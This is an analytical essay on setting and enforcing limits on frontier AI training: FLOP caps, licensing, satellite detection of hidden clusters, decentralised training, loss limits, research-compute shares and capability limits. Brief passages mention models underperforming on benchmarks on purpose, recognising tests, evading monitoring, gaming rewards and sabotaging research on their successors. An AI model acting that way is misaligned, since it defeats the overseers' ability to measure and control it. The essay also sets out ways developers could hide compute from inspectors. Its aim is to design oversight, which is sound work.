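Much dangerous capability may lie below 10^27 FLOP, so the rules for that range matter more than the cap. *A Narrow Path* would require a developer to get approval before training a model above 10^25 FLOP. ControlAI's brief adds a compute licence requiring data centres and cloud providers to track their hardware and check who their customers are. A third licence, for people who build applications on an approved model, would be granted automatically unless they made the model significantly more capable.

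The number of applications looks manageable. Kumar and Manning's highest forecast is 306 models. Even if developers applied to train all of them within three years, regulators would receive only about two applications a week. Failed projects and models kept for internal use would add to this number.

Judging the applications would be harder. A regulator would have to decide whether a model will be safe before it exists, and METR found serious gaps even in Anthropic's case about models that the company had already trained and could test. The regulator would also need enough independence from politicians to refuse applications, which is a lot to expect in China or the United States when each government wants its own companies to lead.

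The 10^25 threshold could also miss models as strong as Kimi K2 Thinking, whose pretraining took less than a third of that compute. Regulators would have to lower the threshold as methods improved, and each reduction would apply the rules to more developers.

Aguirre's safety rules avoid this gap because they depend on autonomy, generality and intelligence as well as compute. Developers must register a model before training if it is strong in two of these three traits. If it is strong in all three, they need advance approval of a safety and security plan, and must later show that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level. Aguirre rates GPT-4 as strong only in generality. The best agents of 2026, which can work for hours on expert tasks with little supervision, would probably count as strong in all three, so most new frontier models would need approval. However, the developer and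 the regulator would again have to predict the model's abilities before training.

Aguirre would also make developers of highly autonomous, general and intelligent systems strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could escape strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably safe, or that it used much less compute than the caps allow.

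The exemption for low compute now looks too generous. Aguirre says only that its threshold should be no more than a tenth of the caps. If regulators set it at exactly a tenth, or 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^19 FLOP/s for running, most Claude models of 2026 would fall under the training threshold despite their abilities. Their developer could avoid strict liability by submitting credible estimates of compute, provided each system ran slowly enough. The training threshold would have to be far lower, perhaps 10^24 FLOP or less, to keep them out of the exemption.

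If regulators wrongly approve a dangerous run, only the cap still limits its size. A cap of 10^27 allows that run to be ten times as large as one at 10^26, so licensing mistakes could be very harmful. Advocates of this design have to trust the regulator much more than MIRI does, since MIRI's cap would forbid the run even if every inspector approved it.

ControlAI's more recent writing puts less weight on a compute figure. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* (Leahy and Alfour, 2026) opposes a purely American ban on new data centres, partly because better algorithms could let companies build superintelligence with the data centres they already have. It cites an estimate that the cost of training a model equivalent to GPT-2 fell from about $43,000 to $73. It calls for an international agreement that bans superintelligence directly and regulates and monitors computing power, but it gives no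 FLOP limit. Without one, governments would need another way to recognise a forbidden training run before it produced a superintelligence.

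## Checking the figure against detection, cost and whom it binds

The methods so far derive a cap from what a model trained with a given amount of compute might do. A regulator also has to consider whether inspectors could, before a run ends, find a cluster capable of breaking the cap. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a model that took 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few. The weights of the best open models take up only about a terabyte, so their owner can easily copy them, and nobody could later prove that every copy was gone.

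### Finding a hidden cluster

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten, divides enforcement into three problems: stopping monitored data centres from breaking the agreement, making sure that newly made chips go only to monitored data centres, and finding existing chips that are undeclared.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the first two problems to remain manageable even under a low cap. Inspectors can monitor each declared chip, and if they still have doubts, they can cut the power to the building. New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies make them. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. If governments tracked every new chip, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

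That search gets harder as the cap falls, because a smaller cluster looks more like an ordinary building. Cooling equipment is the main clue visible from above.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Data centres worldwide with at least this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and supermarkets | Somewhere in between |
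| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The counts are 2023 estimates and include data centres that do no AI work. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits in about 2,000 square metres, and few American commercial buildings that small have a cooling tower. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Electricity records don't single out AI data centres either. A utility would notice a constant load of 10 MW, but smelters, paper mills and Bitcoin mines have such loads too.

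Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody deliberately hid them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. The main evidence is Joshua Clymer's test of a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single analysis can show detection is possible at 10 MW but can't establish the smallest detectable size. Four misses are very little evidence for a detection limit, and intelligence agencies may do better than a program working from public images.

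The limit could also be too optimistic, since recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than finding it in a large country. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that its search of public sources can miss data centres below 100 MW, ten times the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had located facilities holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, although it was looking only for large sites. Ownership records cover 15.7 million chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that more work would reduce the number unaccounted for to roughly a million. They do not rule out that someone could hide a cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger would be difficult to conceal.

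MIRI gives a similar ranking in the notes to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It considers clusters of 100,000 chips easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably fairly easy. It is unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expects those below 100 to be difficult to find. It also lists powers governments have at home, such as compulsory reporting, access to sales records and interviews with data-centre technicians. The limit of 10,000 chips therefore applies best to a country watching an uncooperative rival by satellite. A government searching its own territory could probably find much smaller clusters.

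### How long a breach would take

At 40% utilisation, a little below the 50% the Commission assumes, 10,000 H100s perform about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP a day. Dividing a cap by that output gives the number of days the cluster would need to reach the cap. A similar calculation gives the size of cluster that would take a year.

| Cap | Time on 10,000 H100s | H100s that would break it in a year |
|---|---|---|
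| 2 × 10^21 FLOP (running example) | 8 minutes | One sixth of a chip |
| 10^24 FLOP | 3 days | 80 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 800 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10 months | 8,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 8 years | 80,000 |

Under a cap of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would have to know about a cluster of 10,000 H100s almost before it started running. They would get some warning if the cluster were on a new site, because construction takes months or years, but not if it were in an existing building. Epoch AI uses satellite images to follow construction from land clearing to roofing.

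The last column shows what inspectors must be able to find if nobody would risk a secret run of more than a year. For a cap of 10^26, they must find clusters of 8,000 chips, which is close to the smallest size satellites can detect. For 10^24, they must find clusters of 80. So 10^26 is roughly the lowest cap that satellites alone could support. Even that is optimistic, because with 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation the same cluster works 2.5 times as fast, which raises the lowest such cap to about 3 × 10^26.

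The largest cluster that MIRI would leave unmonitored, 16 H100s, would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, rather than the two years MIRI calculated for faster 8-bit arithmetic. The 16-chip limit would therefore protect the cap well, but only if governments could find every larger cluster.

A lower cap also means many more places to inspect. Inspectors would have to consider up to about 1,300 data centres to check a cap of 10^26, and 10,000 to 30,000 to check a cap of 10^24. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to the notes to MIRI's agreement. The higher cap would therefore need an inspectorate of a familiar size, and the lower cap a much larger one.

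The running example fails this test, since one top gaming card of 2023 could break its cap of 2 × 10^21 FLOP in six months. Without the tenfold safety margin, the cap would be 2 × 10^22, which two H100s could still break within a year. Inspectors could check a cap of 10^26, but it would allow 5,000 times the compute that a developer probably needs to match GPT-4 in January 2027. Any cap low enough to hold capability at GPT-4's level would therefore be too low for inspectors to verify from outside.

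The low cap could still be enforced against companies that sell or publish their models, because they have staff, customers and accounts that an auditor can examine. Secret violations of this cap would do little harm, since better models are already public, but a single violation of a cap meant to prevent superintelligence might cause a catastrophe.

Governments have sometimes limited a ban to what they could check. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground nuclear tests legal because they were hard to detect. MIRI mentions this precedent when it suggests that countries might declare their chips in stages. They would declare clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days, and those above 10,000 in the next thirty. Smaller clusters would follow as inspectors improved, but this would give their owners longer to hide them.

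### Training spread over many sites

These times are based on all the chips being in one place. A developer could instead connect many small clusters over the internet, and MIRI warns that monitoring large data centres gives cheaters a reason to do this.

Ordinary training does not work over such links, because the chips exchange results after every batch of data. At typical home upload speeds, a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years to train, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Newer methods exchange results much less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before combining its changes with those from the other sites. The sites can also compress what they send.

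Spreading training across eight sites instead of one worsens the model about as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI extrapolates this to a factor of 6 for 10,000 sites. On the same trend, the factor would be about 3.5 for 10,000 H100s divided among 625 sites of 16 chips each, so they would need about 10 days instead of 3 to match an ordinary run of 10^24 FLOP. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond eight sites. The chips would cost some $310 million at 2025 prices, so the buyer would leave financial records even if the buildings attracted no attention.

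Real projects have been smaller. The largest decentralised pretraining runs that Epoch AI found used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the largest conventional runs. The largest active network in December 2025, Covenant AI's Templar, ran at about 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At that speed it would reach 10^24 FLOP in 13 days, 10^25 in about four months and 10^26 in three and a half years. Templar is public, so a government could order it to stop, but a secret network might reach a similar speed.

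The compute used in decentralised training runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest conventional runs. Epoch AI thinks the technical problems are solvable but doubts that decentralised networks will gather enough chips to catch up this decade. The decentralised network with the highest output so far was Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. A training network running at its peak speed would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, matching GPT-4's training compute. Decentralised runs could therefore exceed a low cap without catching up with the largest conventional runs. They already threaten caps of 10^24 FLOP and below, could threaten 10^25 soon, and are still a long way from 10^27.

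*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more pessimistic. It warns that governments could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training runs within a decade if decentralised training keeps scaling. It also describes developers dividing a run among several cloud companies to keep each part below the reporting threshold, much as money launderers split deposits. An auditor who saw only one company's records would miss this, so cloud companies would have to combine their figures for each customer.

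Barnett suggests that governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, reducing their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for unusual traffic. A memory limit works against methods in which every site holds the whole model, and MIRI's agreement already includes a limit of 1,280 gigabytes. But such a limit is less effective when each computer holds only part of the model, and Pluralis, a decentralised training company, has trained models this way. Reducing the permitted size would require inspectors to find even smaller clusters, and skilled opponents might disguise their traffic. Barnett therefore also wants to restrict research on decentralised training, since its spread would be hard to reverse.

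### What a run costs and who would have to stop

A low cap also affects people who pose little danger. The cost of a training run gives a rough idea of who they are. Anthropic has indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and Epoch AI estimates its compute at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which works out to about $1 million per 10^24 FLOP. Epoch based its compute estimate partly on the cost, so the two figures are not independent, but MIRI reached about the same rate using rental prices.

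| Training compute | Approximate cost | Known models above it in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^21 FLOP | $2,000 | No count |
| 10^22 FLOP | $10,000 | No count |
| 10^24 FLOP | $1 million | 50 to 100 |
| 10^25 FLOP | $10 million | 33 |
| 10^26 FLOP | $100 million | 1 or 2 |

These costs cover only the final run, not salaries or failed experiments. Twelve developers made the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models also exceeded that level. Only xAI's Grok 3 was clearly above 10^26. Epoch also put Claude Opus 4 above 10^26 but called that estimate speculative, and Nesov's revised figure for the Opus 4 models would put it below. Without a cap, the number of models above these levels would keep rising. Kumar and Manning forecast that 45 to 148 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028.

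A cap of 10^25 FLOP or higher would probably affect no existing purely scientific model. Epoch AI searched for biology and game-playing models above that level and found none. A cap of 10^24 would cover a few, including EvolutionaryScale's protein model ESM3, which took about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It would also cover the Arc Institute's DNA model Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A regulator could exempt these models as scientific tools, but biological models are among those that most worry security experts, so an exemption for science would need its own safety review.

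MIRI's monitored tier, which starts at 10^22 FLOP, affects many more people. Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* covers 81 models above 10^23 FLOP as of 2024. Almost half had public weights, and most of those were trained with between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. Under MIRI's agreement, their developers could still train such models, but only with the inspectors' approval. Most hobbyists would be unaffected, since few would spend $10,000 on a single training run.

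They would not escape the running example's cap, which a student could exceed for about $2,000. Small projects such as nanochat's reproduction of GPT-2, which takes about 2% of the permitted compute, would remain legal. But the cap would also block many models that are far weaker than GPT-4. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that volunteers in several countries helped to train in 2024, took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 30 times the cap. Epoch AI estimates that the model would score about 98 on its capabilities index, compared with 126 for GPT-4. If a regulator sets the cap by what the most efficient developer could do, it will also stop less efficient developers from training harmless models.

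### Who keeps the lead

The cap's level also determines whether companies that are behind can catch up. If the cap is below the compute used to train existing models, a newcomer can match them only by using better methods. Suppose a company trained its best model with 10^26 FLOP just before a cap of 10^24 took effect. If training became six times as efficient each year, a competitor could legally match that model after about two and a half years.

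The competitor would catch up only if the cap stayed fixed and research continued. A cap that fell as fast as methods improved, or a successful ban on research, would keep it from ever catching up. The measures that make a low cap last therefore also preserve the existing lead. Models with public weights reduce that lead, but they do not help anyone match the best closed models.

A cap below the frontier would also favor countries that already have large models. Over half of the large models in Epoch AI's 2024 data came from the United States and a quarter from China. Developers elsewhere would have few large models of their own and little prospect of training new ones, and under MIRI's plan the United States and China would control the agreement. Other governments might reasonably demand access to the existing models in return for joining.

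If the cap is above the frontier, by contrast, the leading companies reach it first and cannot train larger models, while the others can keep increasing their compute until they reach it too. The others may be able to get the hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI expects that these five may have a much larger share within a few years, so a high cap would do more for competition if it took effect soon.

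Even then, few companies could take advantage of it. A run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about a billion dollars, and a developer with only 10,000 H100s would need eight years to finish it. The leaders would also keep their better methods, and could use their spare chips to find more or to run their models for longer on each problem. Perhaps a dozen companies could compete at the top under a high cap, compared with the three or four already ahead when the cap began under a low one.

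These effects give companies and governments a financial or strategic interest in where the cap is set. A company with the best existing model can gain from a cap just below the compute used to train it, while a company that is catching up will prefer a higher one. Neither preference is evidence of how much compute is dangerous. A government could reduce both the leaders' advantage and their interest in a low cap by requiring them to give competitors access to their existing models on fair terms, but it would then have to decide which models were safe enough to share.

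## Limiting loss, capability or the share of compute instead

A FLOP cap loosens whenever training methods improve, and by 2026 they were improving so fast that several people proposed limiting something else. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in late July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about "pacing", or deliberately slowing the most advanced AI development. Proposals since then would limit a model's pretraining loss, the share of a company's compute that goes into research, or the capability of its models. Each of these limits also needs a number, and most of these numbers are less well supported than the FLOP figures.

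### Common limits on pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers compare their models by log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. An evaluator takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token of a test text, then averages the results, as *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains. A log-perplexity of 0.69 corresponds to a typical probability of 50% for the right token.

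OpenAI measures its models on its own internal code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the main values and the abilities Pachocki associates with them. The probabilities follow from the losses.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Abilities that came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
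| Current models | Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | 0.76 | 47% | Breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki prefers loss to benchmarks because models soon reach the top score on a benchmark, while loss has remained a useful measure for years. Loss also reflects improvements in data and pretraining methods, which a FLOP count does not, so a regulator would not have to estimate yearly algorithmic progress to keep the limit equally strict.

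Pachocki's "common limits" would be based on loss and other measurements, and developers would have to reach a safety milestone before passing each limit. One example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be, and thinks developers may not be testing for them yet. A limit of 0.70 would stop developers just before that range. But Pachocki sets no cutoff, and three OpenAI employees quickly said the company was not making a specific proposal, according to Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. The range is an extrapolation from the losses at which earlier abilities appeared. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that nobody had predicted which abilities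 would appear at which loss, which is a good reason not to read much into the exact numbers.

OpenAI may reach the range soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR of OpenAI's figures, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to the range would take roughly three years at the old rate but five or six months at the new one, which would leave very little time to negotiate a limit and build better monitoring.

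The acceleration may be partly an artefact, and the steeper trend covers less than a year. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI risk, pointed out that the test text is code and that developers have trained recent models on more code. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have hidden some of the earlier progress. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions these problems but expresses doubt that they explain the shape of the curve.

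Converting a loss limit into a compute limit requires knowing the floor, the lowest loss that any model could reach on the test. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows it. Suppose methods stay the same and the part of the loss above the floor shrinks with compute as it did in the Chinchilla experiments. Lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would then take about 8 times as much compute if the floor is 0.50, and about 700 times as much if it is 0.65. OpenAI has not published its losses against training FLOP, as Raschka notes, so outsiders can't narrow this range.

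### What loss leaves out

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it as a limit for three reasons, summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, developers can change the measured loss through their choice of training data or test format, and a limit would encourage them to use more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

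Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models support the first objection. The scores are on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. In the running example, a regulator who wanted to hold models near GPT-4's level might have set a loss limit of 0.90, just below GPT-4's 0.91. That limit would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's pretraining barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress came from other sources.

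The third objection is harder to test. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, and the model may learn to get the reward in ways its developer did not intend. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also warns that laboratories could spend their time below the limit looking for better training methods. Kaplan would therefore combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

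Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. The study covers 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicts each model's score on Epoch AI's index from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so 52% of the progress (uncertainty range 35% to 75%) would have continued without any fall in loss.

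If the same holds for closed models, a loss limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that this may not hold once developers can improve their models only through post-training, because they would then put far more effort into it. Halving the speed might still be worthwhile, but capability would keep rising. Ivanov also found that losses on code, web text and other material rose and fell together, which is some evidence against Ord's worry about code.

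### Making the numbers comparable

Two laboratories can report different losses for equally good predictions, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 900 units on a passage. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75. That gap is as large as the improvement from GPT-4 to OpenAI's model at 0.76. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are.

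An evaluator can easily fix this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens and testing every model on the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a neutral third party could easily prepare the text. They work for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has published several pacing proposals.

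They worry more about deliberate manipulation. A model that gave the letter "z" a probability of zero would have an infinite loss on any text containing it, yet could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that, but a developer could more subtly lower the model's confidence. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that a lower loss does not always identify the more accurate model, because loss also depends on confidence. If a developer lowered a model's probability for the right token from 95% to 55%, the model would still pick that token, but its loss on it would rise from 0.05 to 0.60. An auditor could undo this particular change by rescaling the probabilities. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors also read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to bring out abilities the developer has hidden.

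They nevertheless support the proposal. They analyse a simple version in which developers train no model with a lower loss than today's models for at least the next few months. They think there are already good reasons to slow down, so this limit can be set without knowing where the danger begins. They would want a third party to judge compliance, which Pachocki doesn't mention, and some restriction on research into better pretraining. They would prefer other kinds of limit, because they think existing pretrained models may be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build better systems despite a loss limit.

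### Limiting the share of compute spent on research

One alternative they prefer is to limit the share of its compute that a company uses to make AI more capable, as Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. That share would include training new models, testing new methods, preparing data, and running AI agents that help with any of these. The company could use the rest of its compute to serve customers or do safety research.

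In their example, a company starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities research and 19% in serving customers. It trains on 2 percentage points of that 19%, which they also count as capabilities work, for a total of 66%. They suggest a cap of 15% from January 2027. They roughly estimate that it would delay by a year the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems build ever better successors at increasing speed.

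The equation for algorithmic progress, in which the speed of research is proportional to E^λ and E is the compute for experiments, suggests what this estimate depends on. Cutting the share from 66% to 15% divides E by 4.4. If λ is 0.5, research runs at about half speed, so a year's work takes about two years. If λ is 1, it takes more than four. These values of λ are only illustrations, but the delay is about one year with the first and more than three with the second.

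The allowance also grows with the company's total compute. Once that had grown 4.4-fold, 15% of it would equal the original 66%. And the cap doesn't limit single training runs. A company with a million H100s could put 150,000 of them into one run, which at 50% utilisation would reach 10^26 FLOP in 16 days and 10^27 in about five months. A share cap is therefore a way to slow research across a whole company, including the experiments that most FLOP caps don't count.

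To enforce a limit on the share of compute used for capabilities work, a company logs every job on its chips, with the user, the type of chip, the hours and the code or model involved. It converts the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. AI systems and staff then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company publishes the shares, and an outside auditor verifies them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes a snapshot of how Anthropic allocates its compute.

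In a longer version of the plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests a disclosure every two weeks. It would include an estimate of the error and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as unrelated to capabilities. The company would publish it where false statements carry penalties, such as in its safety framework under California's SB 53 and later in its financial reports.

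Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could get around this basic audit. It could hide chips, rent compute elsewhere or describe capabilities research as safety research. They argue that additional checks could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, or two fifths more than the cap allows. The definition of capabilities work is also unclear in borderline cases, and much safety research produces methods that make models more useful.

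They do not expect the plan to prevent a catastrophe by itself. They want governments to use the extra year to set up something more lasting, such as MIRI's agreement.

### Limiting capability

A limit on capability restricts what worries people most. A regulator could in principle forbid any model that scores above a certain level on an index, however the developer achieved it. In the running example, a limit of 133, the top of GPT-4's range on Epoch's index, would ban Kimi K2 Thinking, which a FLOP cap at GPT-4's compute would allow. But nobody would know a model's score until after it had been trained.

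Index scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4, which covers five or six months of progress at the recent pace. Developers near the limit would dispute every test. They could also train their models to do badly on the benchmarks, though keeping the benchmarks private would make that harder. Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising tests, which would make low scores less reassuring.

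In one of Lifland and colleagues' four options for American regulation, companies would have to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. The government would adjust these minimums based on a capability index such as Epoch's, rather than use the index as a direct ban. Companies would have to publish nearly all code and results from the 25%, so that auditors wouldn't need to decide what counts as safety research. A company would then have little reason to use that compute for improvements it wanted to keep secret, since competitors could copy them.

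Another option is to let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. At the recent pace, such models would be about 10 to 12 points behind the newest on Epoch's index. The rule would slow the cycle in which each model helps to build the next, and would delay when a model could sabotage research on its successor. It doesn't require an estimate of how much compute is dangerous, but the permitted models would become more capable as newer ones passed the age limit, and nine months is a best guess. Auditors would also have to recognise which conversations with a model count as AI research.

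Their ideal is a limit on risk itself, enforced by independent assessors. As an example they give an existential risk of less than 1% a month. A company that stayed just under this limit would run a risk of about 11% over a year:

1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 0.11

That is above the 10% chance of extinction that MIRI calls unacceptable. Assessors would have to estimate the risk by judgement and could easily disagree by a factor of ten, although a figure for risk looks more principled than one for FLOP. Lifland and colleagues accept that such a rule would be more vulnerable than the others to an incompetent or malicious government. Their simplest option, a temporary pause, needs almost no measurement, because a company could comply by using all its compute to serve customers.

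### Progress stored up behind a limit

Developers can keep making progress in areas that a limit doesn't restrict. The progress they can't use while the limit is in force is called an overhang, and they can put it to use quickly when the limit ends. Under a loss limit, researchers can keep discovering better pretraining methods that nobody is allowed to use in a large run yet. Under a cap on the share of compute used for research, the company still has the chips and could move them back to research within days. When developers must wait before using or releasing new models, finished models accumulate. Under a FLOP cap, better methods accumulate and, if companies keep buying hardware, so does unused capacity for larger runs.

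Suppose a dangerous system would arrive in January 2029 without any limit. Governments stop progress for all of 2027, but after they lift the limit, developers use their stored methods to make up nine months of the lost year. The system arrives in April 2029, a net delay of three months. Developers also complete two years of progress in 15 months, which leaves less time to notice and fix problems.

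Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, argues that limits on trained models are a bad way to slow AI because a rival country could steal the methods companies accumulate under the limit and force everyone to abandon it. Stein-Perlman prefers to limit research compute. A company under such a cap runs fewer experiments, so it should have fewer unused discoveries to steal.

Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the added time prevents. In the example, the added time in 2027 might be worthwhile even if most of the delay later disappeared, provided governments used it to improve monitoring or negotiate an agreement. If they did nothing with that time, the limit could make matters worse. Governments could also avoid the jump by keeping the limit or lifting it gradually.

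### How the alternatives compare with a FLOP cap

| Limit | What it covers better than a FLOP cap | What it misses | What would justify its level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Better data and pretraining methods | Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning | Evidence of what models at each loss can do after the best post-training |
| Research share of compute | Experiments and AI-assisted research | Large runs within the allowance, and growth in total compute | A measured link between research compute and the speed of progress |
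| Score on a capability index | Gains from any source, once tests can detect them | Untested or hidden abilities | A score at which a specific danger appears, with a margin for error |
| Age of models used for research | AI systems speeding up their own development | Human research and larger runs | An estimate of how much newer models speed up research |

A FLOP cap is easier to apply than a limit on loss, capability or the share of compute, because developers know the compute before training and inspectors can partly check it from outside. Auditors need access to a company's models, code or logs to check any of the other limits. Those limits therefore suit known companies under a government's authority better than secret projects abroad.

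The loss limit is probably the easiest to support with better evidence, because OpenAI has measured 13 pretrained models from GPT-3.5 onwards. If it still has the weights, it could give them all the same up-to-date post-training and test them for specific dangers, such as help with weapons or the ability to do AI research. That would separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of what developers have learned since, and it might show the loss at which each ability first appears. Because the tests wouldn't show what future post-training could add, the limit would still need a safety margin and regular retesting.
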